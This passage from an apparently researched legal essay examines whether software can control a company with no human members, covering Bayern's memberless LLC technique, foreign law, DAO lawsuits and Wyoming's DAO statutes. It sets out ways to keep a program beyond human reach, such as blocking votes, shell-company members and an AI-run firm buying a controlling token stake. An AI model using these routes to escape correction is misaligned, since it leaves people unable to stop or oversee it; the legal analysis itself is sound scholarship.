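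The other design keeps human members but makes it practically impossible for them to act. Bayern borrows the term "vetogate" from the study of legislatures, where it means a point at which opponents can block a bill. He imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and each paid a small sum to join. Any new decision or amendment needs 990 of them to agree. The founder also pays 20 of the members to vote no on everything, which leaves at most 980 votes in favour. The program continues to run the business because nobody can assemble the votes to stop it.

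A few sympathetic people would probably do just as well. Four friends could remain members, require unanimous consent for any interference with the program, and promise each other not to interfere or try to dissolve the company. This would protect the program better than keeping the founder as sole member, because a sole member can normally rewrite the agreement at any time and take the money, while any one of the four friends could block the other three.

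Any member can ask a court to dissolve the company, a risk that a memberless company avoids. The uniform act allows dissolution when it is "not reasonably practicable" to carry on the business in line with its operating agreement, and the agreement cannot remove that ground. But courts grant such requests sparingly. In a 2010 case about 1545 Ocean Avenue, LLC, a New York appeals court held that deadlock justifies dissolution only if the company cannot operate under its agreement to achieve its purpose. If the purpose is to let a program store files, and the program is storing them, a dispute among the members is unlikely to justify dissolution.

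Bayern also mentions a cruder possibility, in which a founder leaves an LLC with no real members and names an imaginary one whenever somebody asks. Outsiders would have trouble discovering this because operating agreements are private.

### Why an LLC and not a corporation?

An ordinary corporation has a board of directors, and section 141(b) of Delaware's corporation law requires every director to be a natural person. Nora could not appoint the program, or even another company, as a director. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template for states' corporation laws, also requires directors to be human.

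Under that model act, the shareholders can agree to abolish the board. They could presumably replace it with a program, since their agreement can set out how the corporation makes decisions. But they cannot abolish the shareholders. As Bayern explains in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, a corporation must have shares that carry full voting rights, and a sole shareholder could probably cancel the agreement at any time. A corporation under the model act could therefore have no human directors, but it would still have an owner who could take back control.

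Partnerships are flexible too, but forming one takes at least two people or companies, and an ordinary partnership does not protect its partners from its debts. An LLC needs only one member to begin, gives that member limited liability, and does not need a board or annual meetings. Bayern notes that Delaware's LLC act has a stated policy of giving "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract". He concludes that an operating agreement alone can direct an LLC, whereas a traditional corporation needs a board to appoint people who act for it.

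### England, Germany and Switzerland

In 2017, Bayern and colleagues, who included specialists in British, German and Swiss law, asked whether a program could take over a company in those countries. They found some room for memberless organisations, but the larger obstacle was usually the requirement that a human hold office.

A British company must have at least one director who is a natural person, which rules out a company that only a program controls. The study found a limited liability partnership (LLP) more promising. An LLP has no board, its members can be companies, and they can set almost any rules for running it. Two companies could therefore form an LLP and agree that it will do what a program determines. If those companies are British, however, each still needs a human director.

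Bayern and colleagues also considered an LLP whose two members leave at the same moment. British law makes a member personally liable if he or she knowingly lets an LLP trade for more than six months with fewer than two members, but here there would be nobody left to hold liable. No rule automatically closes the LLP, but the arrangement probably would not last. A creditor could ask a court to wind the LLP up. Without members, the LLP also could not approve its annual accounts, and if it repeatedly failed to file them, the registrar could eventually strike it off. The researchers concluded that an LLP that kept two members was the better option.

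German lawyers have argued about memberless companies for more than a century. The German counterpart of an LLC is the GmbH, which a single person has been able to form since 1980. A GmbH can lose its only member by acquiring its own shares, for example when the member dies and leaves them to the company. Max Hachenburg wrote in 1915 that the company could then continue indefinitely. Most German scholars now think it can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves, but they disagree about whether dissolution begins automatically.

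One of the main arguments against a permanent memberless GmbH is that it has nobody to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues suggest that a program could make them, which is ingenious but does not overcome a separate German rule that only natural persons can be directors. They acknowledge the rule and still conclude that a memberless GmbH could give a program some or all of the powers of a legal person. That seems optimistic, since a human director would still hold the formal power to act for the company. They are also wrong to suggest that a GmbH's member must be human, because companies routinely own GmbH subsidiaries.

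Switzerland is stricter about ownership. A Swiss stock corporation or limited liability company cannot own all of its own shares, either directly or through a subsidiary. Both also need at least one human in charge. A program could run the business from day to day, but courts might treat this as unlawful delegation and hold the directors liable for the program's decisions as if they had made them. A cautious director would want the shareholders to promise to cover any losses.

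A Swiss foundation never has members, because it is a fund of property set aside for a purpose. The study found that a storage service for the benefit of its users or a permanent digital archive would be an acceptable purpose. The foundation would still need a board of human trustees, normally at least three, and a government authority would supervise it permanently. It would also need someone to benefit from its work, so the authorities might refuse a foundation whose only purpose was to keep a program running for the program's own sake.

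## Would a court accept a company with no members?

No court appears to have ruled on a memberless LLC governed by software, so Bayern's technique rests on a reading of the LLC statutes, supported by the drafters' commentary and by comparisons with other kinds of company. The European variants are also untested in court. In 2017, Bayern and colleagues knew of no lawsuit over the British variant.

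In the closest American ruling, *L.B. Whitfield, III Family LLC v. Whitfield et al*, the Alabama Supreme Court agreed in 2014 that a family LLC had dissolved when its only member died and had to wind up its affairs, according to Justia. But it held that the trial judge was wrong to order the company to return its 22 voting shares in Whitfield Foods to three sisters alone. The case shows that judges will apply a dissolution rule to a company that has lost its last member, and that relatives may then dispute who gets its assets. However, the case did not involve software, and a founder like Nora would argue that her operating agreement had overridden the rule.

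### Do the statutes presuppose members?

Bayern's main critic on the law is Matthew Scherer, an American lawyer. His argument in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) relies heavily on definitions. New York's statute defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so on Scherer's reading, Pinebox would stop being an LLC as soon as Nora left, whatever its agreement provided. He argues similarly that in Florida, Washington and Wyoming, which follow the uniform act, an LLC must be managed by its members or by managers, so courts would not recognise one that has neither.

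Bayern replies that definitions are not enough to rule out a memberless LLC. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same statute provides for an LLC that has lost all its members. The uniform act defines a member-managed LLC simply as one that is not manager-managed. Pinebox has no managers, so it fits that definition even when it has no members. The Uniform Law Commission has also had a rule since 1953 that its drafters should keep substantive provisions out of definitions.

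Partnership lawyers have had much the same argument. The uniform partnership act defines a partnership as an association of two or more persons, and Robert Hillman inferred that a partnership must dissolve when only one partner is left. Donald Weidner, the act's chief drafter, thought Hillman was reading too much into the definition, since the act has three separate articles on how partnerships break up.

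Scherer also points out that New York's statute refers to a manager as "him or her", which he takes as a sign that the legislature expected humans to have ultimate control. This is weak evidence, because companies have managed other companies for decades, and statutes often use the same pronouns for creditors and applicants that may be corporations.

Scherer has a stronger argument about the purpose of these laws. Most of them treat a lack of members as a gap that somebody will fill, and Nevada tries to prevent the gap from arising. Under its statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Events requiring dissolution and winding up of affairs*, a dead sole member's status may pass to the heirs without anyone's consent, unless the company's documents provide otherwise. This rule suggests that the legislature did not want companies to have no members.

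Bayern answers that if a definition does not rule out a temporary lack of members, a judge cannot use it to decide how long "temporary" is. He also cites states that seem lenient about memberless LLCs, such as Virginia and North Carolina, which removed a requirement that an LLC have "one or more initial members" when it forms. But some of these provisions exist for shelf companies awaiting their first owner, which are very different from a company whose owners have left permanently.

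Scherer's objection is stronger in New York and Delaware than under the uniform act. In those two states, the company survives a gap in membership because a new member eventually joins, so a judge could reasonably conclude that the gap has to end. The uniform act gives less support for that conclusion because its 90-day rule is only a default.

### Can an agreement outlive its parties?

An agreement normally takes two people. Pachman recounts in *The Sole Member's Death* that states designed LLCs for two or more members, like partnerships, and authorised single-member LLCs only later. An operating agreement that Nora makes with herself looks more like a resolution than a contract, and once she has left, it is unclear whether anyone is still a party to it.

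Legislatures have largely dealt with the first part of this objection. The uniform act's definition of an operating agreement includes one made by a sole member. The act also binds the company to the agreement, even if the company has not consented to it, and lets the company enforce it. Pinebox is therefore still bound after Nora leaves. To make this clearer, she could have Pinebox sign the agreement too, an option Bayern mentioned in an earlier version of the technique. He also reads Minnesota's statute as allowing for a company that has an operating agreement but no members.

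It is harder to see who would enforce the agreement. Suppose the program ignored clause 6, under which Pinebox makes no payouts, and sent $5,000 to a stranger. Pinebox could in principle sue to recover the money, but it acts through the same program that sent it. Outsiders and judges could still use the agreement to tell which acts count as Pinebox's, which is the main thing Bayern needs from it. But the agreement would do little to make the program follow the rules unless Nora had given someone else a right to act if Pinebox broke them, for example by borrowing money on terms that let the lender demand repayment.

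### Would a judge call the result absurd?

Judges sometimes reject a literal reading of a statute because it leads to an absurd result. Scherer expects them to reject a reading that allows a company with no members. Bayern takes this objection more seriously than the arguments about definitions. He says he would not defend a literal reading that led to bad results, even if they weren't absurd, but he doubts that this one does.

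His reply begins with how the question would reach a court. In his example, a robot causes a memberless LLC to buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC, and somebody sues. If the judge declares the company invalid, should the seller get the house back and also keep the $350,000? Should the state seize the house and auction it? An online storage company might have completed millions of transactions by the time anyone objected, and undoing them would hurt innocent customers.

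This is a good reason not to reverse past deals, but it does not show that the company should continue. A judge could leave the sale alone and order the company to wind up, which would mean selling the house, paying its debts and closing. The seller and the customers would lose nothing they had bargained for. But Nora gave up her right to payouts, so it is unclear who should receive the money left over, and the Whitfield case suggests that people would argue about it.

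Bayern also argues that a company with no members can serve ordinary human purposes. He imagines an organisation that awards grants to people who produce mathematical proofs a computer can check. The founders might want software to choose the winners so that no founder could favour a friend. The people who benefit would change from year to year and would not be natural candidates for membership. A judge would seem to have little reason to find such a company absurd.

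Some lawyers accept Bayern's reading of the law but dislike its consequences. LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treats it as established in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that anyone can give an algorithm legal personhood by putting it in control of an LLC. LoPucki then argues that such companies would have their greatest advantage in crime, because they are harder to catch than human beings and impossible to punish. Bayern replies that people already abuse ordinary LLCs, for instance to hide who owns expensive property, and nobody calls the LLC statutes absurd for that reason. He thinks the law should deal with the abuse itself.

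Burri, one of Bayern's co-authors, points out in *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence* that most of the techniques rely on rules designed for transitions in a company's life, such as winding up. He asks whether an entrepreneur should be allowed to prolong such a period just to preserve an AI's legal personality, and expects challenges wherever someone tries it. A judge who wanted to refuse could reason that these rules protect creditors and heirs while a company closes or changes hands, and that Pinebox would not be using them for either purpose.

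In 2019, Bayern could also argue that policy was moving his way. Vermont had recently authorised a kind of LLC that could govern itself "in whole or in part" through blockchain technology, and the European Parliament had proposed a legal status for the most sophisticated robots. The direction is less clear now that North Dakota and Utah have joined Idaho in denying AI legal personhood, and the bills in Ohio and Missouri would keep AI out of management. None of this changes the uniform act, but a judge who wanted to rule against Pinebox would find more support in recent legislation than Bayern's essay suggests.

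### Who could bring the case?

Even a judge who objected to a memberless LLC could act only if somebody brought a case. Bayern asks what claim a robot's neighbours would have, since LLC law gives them no right to a human neighbour. A seller who learns afterwards that software controlled the buyer has still been paid in full. An LLC's members can normally ask a court to dissolve it, but this company has no members to do so.

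This last point depends on whether the founder withdraws or dies. New York's statute allows a court to dissolve an LLC on an application "by or for a member", and New York Business Divorce (2025), a blog on disputes between business owners, describes an appeal over the meaning of those words. The executor of a dead member of 5178 Holdings wanted the company dissolved. The other side argued that only a member could apply, but the court allowed the executor to apply on the member's behalf. The law firm Farrell Fritz has reported an appellate ruling in favour of a dead member's estate for three years running. If Nora stayed in Pinebox until she died, her executor might therefore be able to ask a New York court to dissolve it, so she would protect the program better by withdrawing before then.

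State officials can ask a court to dissolve an LLC without a member's help. Wurtzel, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Liability Company That Listed Unaffiliated Non-Party As Service Agent*, report that in November 2025 a New York judge dissolved The Source of Wisdom LLC at the attorney general's request. The company's public filing had named someone with no connection to it as its agent for receiving legal papers. That case involved fraud, and having no members is not fraudulent in itself. But Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to cancel an LLC's certificate for "abuse or misuse" of its powers or existence, and an official could argue that this broad wording covers a permanently memberless company. Bayern accepts that the state can sue or dissolve these companies, so his argument about standing protects them mainly from private objectors.

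Bayern also thinks the authorities would have trouble finding out. Operating agreements are private, and the people behind a company could lie about theirs or rewrite it during a lawsuit. This may be true, but it shows only that the law would be hard to enforce. Lying would also be risky for a founder, since false statements are what allowed New York to act against The Source of Wisdom.

The question might instead come up in an unrelated dispute. Suppose Pinebox sues a customer for $600 in unpaid fees, and the customer's lawyer argues that a company with no members no longer exists. This defence would probably fail even if Scherer were right about dissolution, because a dissolved LLC can still bring and defend lawsuits while it winds up. Scherer cites a 1934 New York decision that a dissolved corporation cannot sue or be sued, but Bayern points out that the state's highest court reversed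 it the following year, holding that a company keeps enough "life" to defend its right to exist.

### A member with no power

Bayern's most important reply holds even if he loses all these arguments. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, he asks whether an LLC with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only if they all agree. Nobody disputes that an LLC can have just one member, so a program needs only one cooperative person. If a court banned the memberless form, Nora could remain a member in name, or a friend could take her place, and Pinebox would go on renting out storage as before. Scherer seems to accept this. In a blog post that Bayern quotes, Scherer could find no provisions that would "obviously prevent or even discourage such a setup".

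Courts have upheld companies with nominal members. When the House of Lords decided *Salomon v Salomon* in 1896, English law required a company to have at least seven members. Aron Salomon met the requirement by giving one share each to his wife and five children, and he kept control by holding nearly all the shares himself. The judges accepted the company as a separate legal person, although many people had believed that Parliament never meant to allow one-person companies.

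But a nominal member can still have power. Bayern himself calls an arrangement that depends on a lone founder "fragile". Under the default terms, Nora could dismiss the program at any time. Having one member is equivalent to having none only if the agreement also limits her power, for example by making any amendment depend on a condition that she is unlikely ever to meet.

A ban on memberless companies would therefore achieve little by itself. A legislature could also require at least one member to have the power to overrule the program, but it would have to decide how much power is enough. Ordinary businesses often need a large majority, or everyone's consent, to change their rules, and some become deadlocked for long periods. Bayern doubts that anyone could draw a workable line between an autonomous company and a nearly autonomous one.

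An easier way to make membership matter may be to make the member financially responsible for the company. Under Delaware's 2026 draft, an AI-managed company would have a single member who is responsible for keeping it adequately funded, according to Fortune (2026). A member who could lose money has a reason to watch the program and to insist on being able to stop it. Bayern's comparison works best under current LLC law, which requires almost nothing of a member.

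### Organisations that already have no owner

Ownerless organisations are common. Bayern and colleagues mention the Internet Archive, a traditional nonprofit with a board, officers and employees, which Brewster Kahle founded in 1996 to preserve websites, books and music. They then imagine a founder who wants a similar archive but leaves it to software because he doesn't trust people to look after it forever. Neither archive would have an owner to receive profits, since both are nonprofits, but the imagined one would also have nobody on its board.

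Other legal forms without owners also keep someone in charge. An American nonprofit corporation can have no members, but it needs directors. A purpose trust has no human beneficiary and holds property for a purpose such as looking after a pet or a grave. Common-law courts were traditionally reluctant to allow such trusts unless they were charitable, because nobody could go to court to enforce them. Many American states now permit them for a limited period and let the founder or a court appoint an enforcer.

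| Form | Who owns it or benefits by right | Who is in charge | Who can object to how it is run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss foundation | No owner, but it must benefit someone | Human trustees | A government supervisor |
| American charity without members | Nobody | Human directors | The state attorney general |
| Purpose trust | Nobody | A trustee | An enforcer |
| Memberless LLC | Nobody | No person, if Bayern is right | State officials, on limited grounds |

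A trustee can be a company, but a trust company ordinarily has human directors. Nora could try to appoint a memberless LLC as trustee, but that would only raise the same question about the LLC.

The Swiss lawyer Daniel Häusermann, another co-author of the 2017 study, examined Bayern's proposal with these distinctions in mind. In *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, he agrees with the joint study that Swiss companies need an owner as well as a human in charge. They need an owner because a Swiss corporation cannot vote its own shares. If it owned all of them, nobody could vote at the annual shareholders' meeting.

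His alternative is a not-for-profit foundation that owns the software and whose purpose is the software's work. Under Swiss law, a foundation can run a business as long as it does not pursue profit for its own sake, and its purpose can be eccentric. If its purpose is to preserve a business, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court treats everyone with a stake in that business as a beneficiary. Pinebox's customers could therefore be the beneficiaries of a Swiss Pinebox, although its trustees could still overrule the program.

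One objection German critics have raised to the memberless company is that it could evade the law of foundations. The founder of a foundation gives up ownership and accepts rules about its purpose and management, while a founder who removes all the members of an LLC gets the same permanence without those rules. This seems a better argument against the technique than any statutory definition, because it explains why a legislature might tolerate other ownerless organisations and still object to this one. But it is an argument for changing the LLC statutes, and American judges would first have to apply the existing ones.

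Häusermann also doubts that many people would want a company without owners. He suggests that once software can run a business by itself, there may be more demand for companies whose human owners collect the profits and keep a say in how the business is run.

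## Does Wyoming's DAO law let code run a company without people?

Wyoming's law for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) has not let code run a company without people since 2022. The law originally let a smart contract manage a company, but the legislature changed this within a year. A company registered under the law must now dissolve if no human controls it. Registration is voluntary, though, and an ordinary Wyoming LLC does not have to meet this condition.

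DAOs mostly wanted a legal form to protect their participants from lawsuits. Three federal cases in California show what can happen to a DAO that never registers.

### Three DAOs in court

The bZx Protocol was software for lending cryptocurrency and trading with borrowed money. A company called bZeroX LLC controlled it until August 2021, when its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, moved control to a DAO and dissolved the company. From then on, anyone who held the DAO's tokens could propose changes and vote on them. Kistner said on a public call that one advantage of the move was that bZx could do nothing if regulators asked it to comply with their rules, because "we've given it all to the community".

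That November, a hacker emailed one of the developers a Word document containing malicious software, obtained the developer's private key (in effect a password), and took about $55 million of users' cryptocurrency. The DAO approved a compensation plan that, according to the victims, would take thousands of years to repay them. Nineteen victims, who had lost a combined $1.7 million, sued for negligence, arguing that the DAO was a general partnership.

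Under California law, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners, even if they never meant to be. Each partner is normally liable for all of the partnership's debts, so a victim can collect the full amount from any partner who has the money. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California ruled in March 2023 that the claim could proceed against Kistner and two companies that the victims alleged were also partners. It dismissed the claims against Bean, bZeroX and a related company but allowed the victims to try again.

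The court decided only whether the lawsuit could continue, and, as Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* points out, it had to accept the victims' version of the facts. Goodwin's *Court Holds All DAO Governance Token Holders Can Be Held Responsible* (2023) overstates the ruling by describing it as holding every governance token holder responsible for the losses. JD Supra's *DAO or Dare* says more accurately that the victims had plausibly alleged a partnership.

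By then bZx had a successor, the Ooki DAO, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator for derivatives, had sued it for running an illegal trading platform. The CFTC had trouble delivering the legal papers and, according to Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*, asked the court for permission to use the help chat box and discussion forum on the DAO's website. The court agreed, and found that the Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association that could be sued. The CFTC had defined the association as the token holders who had used their tokens to vote.

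Nobody came forward to defend Ooki DAO. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the cryptocurrency firm Grayscale, gave a likely reason in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*: anyone who appeared in court would have identified themselves as a member and might have become personally liable. The CFTC won by default in June 2023. *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley* (2023) reported a penalty of $643,542 and permanent bans on trading and registration.

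If voting makes a token holder a member, as it does under the CFTC's definition, a cautious holder should never vote, and fewer people will then monitor the code.

Lido DAO, a much larger organisation, pools customers' ether and "stakes" it, putting it up as collateral to help validate transactions on the Ethereum blockchain in return for rewards. It allegedly had more than $30 billion staked and kept about $50 million a year in fees. In 2023, Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of its tokens, sold them at a loss, and sued. He argued that Lido should have registered the tokens as securities, and that four investment firms were liable as its partners.

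Lido DAO didn't respond to the lawsuit. In a proposal published by Goverland, its token holders were asked to approve 200,000 DAI (a cryptocurrency designed to be worth a dollar) so that a company called Dolphin could seek dismissal without admitting that Lido DAO was a legal person. Dolphin then argued in court that Lido was just software that no particular person or group owned or operated.

This argument resembles the one Air Canada made about its chatbot, and it also failed. In November 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* that the lawsuit described "an entity run by people". Lido made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 employees. Judge Vince Chhabria allowed the claims to continue against Lido and three of the four investors, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly. He dismissed the claims against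 the fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had alleged little more than that it bought tokens.

Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) attributes the result mainly to the argument that these investors took a meaningful part in running Lido. On that theory, Samuels was not a partner, although he too had held tokens. But Chhabria left open whether the evidence would show a wider partnership, perhaps including every token holder. In September 2025, a judge ruled that the long delay had waived any right to arbitration, according to Duane Morris' *Key Crypto Class Action Trends, Rulings* (2025). None of these rulings against the three DAOs followed a trial, so the risk to an ordinary token holder is real but hard to measure.

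Chhabria's reasoning also matters for software that really does run by itself. If nobody had voted, worked for Lido or shared in its income, Samuels might have had no partnership to sue, but there would also have been none to own the treasury. An unregistered DAO can become a legal entity only because of the people or companies in it, so software without any would need a registered entity to own anything.

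### The 2021 act

The *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* (2021), which took effect that July, lets a DAO register as an LLC. The LLC's articles of organization, the public document that forms it, must declare it to be a DAO. Wyoming's ordinary LLC law applies wherever the act has no rule of its own.

If Nora had registered Pinebox, her automated storage business, under this act in the summer of 2021, she would have had to put "DAO", "LAO" or "DAO LLC" in its name and appoint a registered agent in Wyoming. The company would also have needed at least one member, though Nora could have formed it without being a member.

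She could then have chosen between a "member managed" DAO, run by its members, and an "algorithmically managed" one, run by its smart contract. If the articles did not specify a type, the law presumed that the DAO was member managed.

The act also gave the company's smart contract priority over its articles when the two conflicted, except on a few compulsory matters such as the declaration that the company was a DAO. The articles in turn prevailed over the operating agreement. The 2021 act would have provided by law much of what Nora's own clauses have to provide in an ordinary LLC.

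Members had fewer rights than in many LLCs. Unless the company's documents provided otherwise, they did not owe each other fiduciary duties, meaning duties to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit. They still had to deal with each other fairly and in good faith. A member could not demand records that were already visible on a public blockchain, and could leave only on the terms in the company's documents or code. By default, a member who left lost all financial and voting rights.

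The act protected human control, at least indirectly, by letting an algorithmically managed DAO form only if its smart contracts could be updated. The DAO's articles also had to give a public identifier for any smart contract used to run it, and somebody had to amend the articles whenever the code changed. But the act did not specify who must be able to update the contracts, so Nora could perhaps have given that power to the program.

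A DAO had to dissolve in any of these situations:

- Its fixed term ended.
- A majority of the members voted to dissolve it, if it was member managed.
- An event specified in its smart contracts, articles or operating agreement occurred.
- It approved no proposals or took no actions for a year.
- The secretary of state ordered it to dissolve because it no longer had a lawful purpose.

Little on this list would have threatened Pinebox. It accepts storage orders every day, so it is plainly taking actions, and the members' right to dissolve a DAO by majority vote did not apply to algorithmically managed ones. The one member the law required could presumably have been another company, as in any LLC, and the same program could have run that company too. On paper, the 2021 act came close to giving Bayern what he wanted without needing a memberless LLC.

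### The 2022 amendment

Wyoming's legislature abolished the algorithmically managed type of DAO in *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022), which took effect immediately. The amended statute, *Definition and Election of Decentralized Autonomous Organization Status* (2022), requires a DAO's articles to explain how its members will manage it, including "to what extent the management will be conducted algorithmically".

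The Wyoming Legislative Service Office's summary, *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments*, explains that a DAO no longer has to be one type or the other. Management belongs either to the members or to the members together with the smart contracts. Nora could still have code make nearly all of Pinebox's decisions, but she could no longer leave management to the code alone. Law-firm summaries of the original act, such as Frost Brown Todd's *Wyoming Paves Way for DAO Legal Company Status*, are therefore a poor guide to the current law.

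The amendment also requires every smart contract a DAO uses to be changeable. Its new definition of a smart contract refers to code "relying on a blockchain", so an AI model on an ordinary server might not count as one. Nora could probably meet this definition by using a smart contract that carries out any instruction the AI has digitally signed.

The change that matters most for AI is that a DAO must now dissolve if it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person". It must also dissolve if all its members have withdrawn. Wyoming Statutes' *§ 17-31-114 — Dissolution* (2026) shows that the rule on human control is still in force.

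"Any interested party" can ask a court to dissolve the DAO, and the court must do so if it finds that a listed event has occurred. Staff comments on an earlier draft, *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments* (2022), explain that this procedure was meant as a backup, for example if no human remained in control. The draft would have sent petitions to the secretary of state instead of a court and given the secretary 90 days to investigate.

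These rules close most of the gaps that a memberless LLC depends on. Wyoming's DAO law has no grace period like the uniform act's 90 days. Nora probably could not avoid the new rules by drafting different terms either, because a DAO's articles and smart contracts govern its affairs "except as otherwise provided in this chapter". A customer or creditor might also count as an interested party, a term the act doesn't define, whereas private objectors would usually have no right to ask a court to dissolve an ordinary LLC.

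The law is weaker on detection, because it requires a DAO to disclose its code but not to name whoever controls it. State senator Rothfuss told Cowboy State Daily, in *Ambiguous Federal Regs On Digital An Opportunity For Wyoming, Says State Senator* (2023), that some companies had at first supplied only "a web page that has a white paper on it". The legislature responded with *Enrolled Act No. 54, Senate* (2023), which defines the required identifier as a public address that identifies a smart contract. An official could use that address to find Pinebox's code and still not know whether Nora was alive.

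### What counts as human control?

The DAO law does not define "control". If Nora is Pinebox's only member and can replace its code whenever she likes, she surely controls it, even if she has not looked at it for a year. The rule only requires that a human be able to intervene.

The result should be different if she remains a member but the company's documents leave her nothing to decide, because Pinebox would then not be under human control. Since Wyoming's rule depends on control and not just membership, it answers Bayern's point about powerless members, at least for DAOs.

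The rule is harder to apply to a large group. In a DAO whose 5,000 token holders have roughly equal holdings, no single person has control. Read literally, the law might require such a DAO to dissolve, even though it was written for just this kind of organisation. A judge would therefore probably accept control by people acting together. But the judge would then have to decide how difficult collective action can become before people no longer control the company. Bayern, whose example is an LLC with 1,000 members who can never assemble enough votes to change anything, doubted that anyone could draw that line.

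Real DAOs may seldom be that evenly balanced. When Lido's founders created a billion tokens in 2020, they put 36 percent into its treasury and gave the other 64 percent to themselves and early investors. Paradigm later bought 100 million tokens, about 760,000 times as many as Samuels did. According to Samuels, the founders and early institutional investors held a majority and so decided the votes. Dragonfly used its tokens to vote for a sale of more tokens to itself. These allegations concern only one DAO, and the court had to assume they were true, but they describe something closer to a company with a few large shareholders than to a program that governs itself.

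Counting tokens can also fail to show who controls a DAO. Token holders formally governed bZx, but one developer's key gave access to its funds on two of the three blockchains it used. Even thousands of token holders could not have stopped whoever had that key from quickly emptying those accounts. A court applying Wyoming's rule would need to know who holds the keys and who can change the code, as well as who has the votes.

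Concentrated voting power usually makes it easy to find a human in control, but it could also let software take over. Suppose an AI-run company gradually bought 51 percent of a DAO's voting tokens. It could then outvote the human members every time, even if there were thousands of them, without anyone amending the DAO's documents. Wyoming's rule would apply if no human controlled the company. The minority holders would have good reason to petition if they found out who or what controlled it.

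### A nonprofit with a hundred members

Wyoming created a second legal form for DAOs, usually called a DUNA, in the *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024). The form became available in July 2024 and suits an existing group that does not want to become an LLC. At least 100 members must agree to pursue a common nonprofit purpose, and their agreement can be implied from what they do.

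A DUNA addresses the problems that bZx and Ooki ran into. It is a legal entity separate from its members, so it can own property and go to court in its own name. Nobody owes its debts merely for being a member or helping to manage it. If somebody hacked a DUNA, the victims could sue it, but they would need another reason to sue a person who had only voted. A DUNA can also appoint an agent to receive legal papers, and a lawyer can defend it without exposing the members to a judgment against it.

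Although a DUNA is a nonprofit, it can trade and make a profit as long as it uses the money for its nonprofit purpose. It cannot pay dividends, but it can pay people reasonable amounts for their services, which may include voting. The ban on dividends would be a serious restriction for Lido's investors but not for a program, which has no use for them.

The DUNA suits organizations run by code better than the DAO LLC does in several ways. It can use smart contracts for its governance "in whole or in part", and its rules can make the code "fully immutable", so nobody can change it. It doesn't need to have an administrator or keep a list of members. It exists perpetually by default, and the act doesn't require it to dissolve if human control ends.

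A DUNA's 100 members do not have to be human. The act defines a member as a person with certain governance rights, and its definition of "person" includes corporations, trusts, partnerships and other legal entities, so a founder could fill a DUNA with 100 shell companies that all follow the same program. A court might refuse to accept that the shell companies had joined by mutual consent, and the act allows a court to order dissolution without listing the grounds. This would also be a clumsy way to give software a legal entity to act through, since each shell company would need its own paperwork.

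A less obvious method would be to have 99 genuine members who each hold one token, and one company that holds 1,000. By default, a DUNA decides by a majority of the voting interests that take part, and voting interests can be based on token holdings. The company could then outvote the other 99 members combined, even though the DUNA meets the 100-member minimum.

People would still be useful for some tasks. For example, to sell land, a DUNA must record a document that names a person who may transfer the land, and someone else must sign that document. The act's definition of "person" allows either to be a company, but the county clerk will still expect somebody to sign.

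The legislature revised the act in 2026 and kept the 100-member minimum. According to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Unincorporated nonprofit associations-amendments* (2026), a DUNA that falls below 100 members automatically becomes an ordinary unincorporated nonprofit association, unless its own rules provide otherwise. *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026) keeps the condition that the DUNA must qualify as an ordinary association. If it doesn't qualify, falling below 100 members can still lead to dissolution.

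### Code's company or the token holders'?

Wyoming has therefore had three different answers to the question of how far code can replace people in a DAO.

| Form | Members required | Human role | Management by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAO LLC under the 2021 act | At least one | No requirement of human control | The smart contract could be the manager |
| DAO LLC since 2022 | At least one | At least one human must be in control | Alongside the members, to the extent the articles state |
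| DUNA since 2024 | At least 100, who can include companies | No requirement of human control, and no administrator needed | In whole or in part, and the code can be unchangeable |

Tennessee, Utah and the Marshall Islands also have DAO laws. Bayern found Vermont's blockchain LLC encouraging, but allowing code to govern a company is different from allowing a company to have no members. A Vermont company could let a smart contract make every decision and still have owners who collect the profits.

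The same distinction explains most of what Wyoming has done. Its laws give token holders a company, or something like one, and let them use code to run it. The holders are protected from the kind of lawsuit that bZx faced, and the organisation can own its treasury in its own name. The 2021 act went further and let a smart contract manage the company, but the legislature withdrew that option almost at once. The DUNA allows code a larger role, but it requires 100 members, which makes sense only for a group of people with a shared purpose.

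Wyoming's 2021 act expressly leaves the law unchanged for an LLC that does not choose to become a DAO. If Nora wants software to run Pinebox after she leaves, she can therefore form an ordinary LLC without "DAO" in its name and write the program into the operating agreement. The rule that a human must be in control would not apply, but Pinebox's survival would depend on whether a court accepted Bayern's reading of the ordinary LLC statute.

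## What would Delaware's and Argentina's drafts allow?

Delaware's draft would let an AI system serve as a company's manager, as Wyoming briefly let a smart contract do. The company would need an owner at all times and would dissolve without one, so the draft would not allow Bayern's memberless company. But the owner could be another company, and the draft doesn't require a human to own or control that second company. Under Argentina's bill, a "non-human corporation" would have a human legal representative, and whoever set it up would have unlimited liability.

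The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated June 2, would create a new type of company called the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. It would also set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which businesses can test something new with some of the usual rules waived.

### An AI system as manager

An AIC's manager must be an AI agent, so Imani could not hold the job. The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions and acts on predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention".

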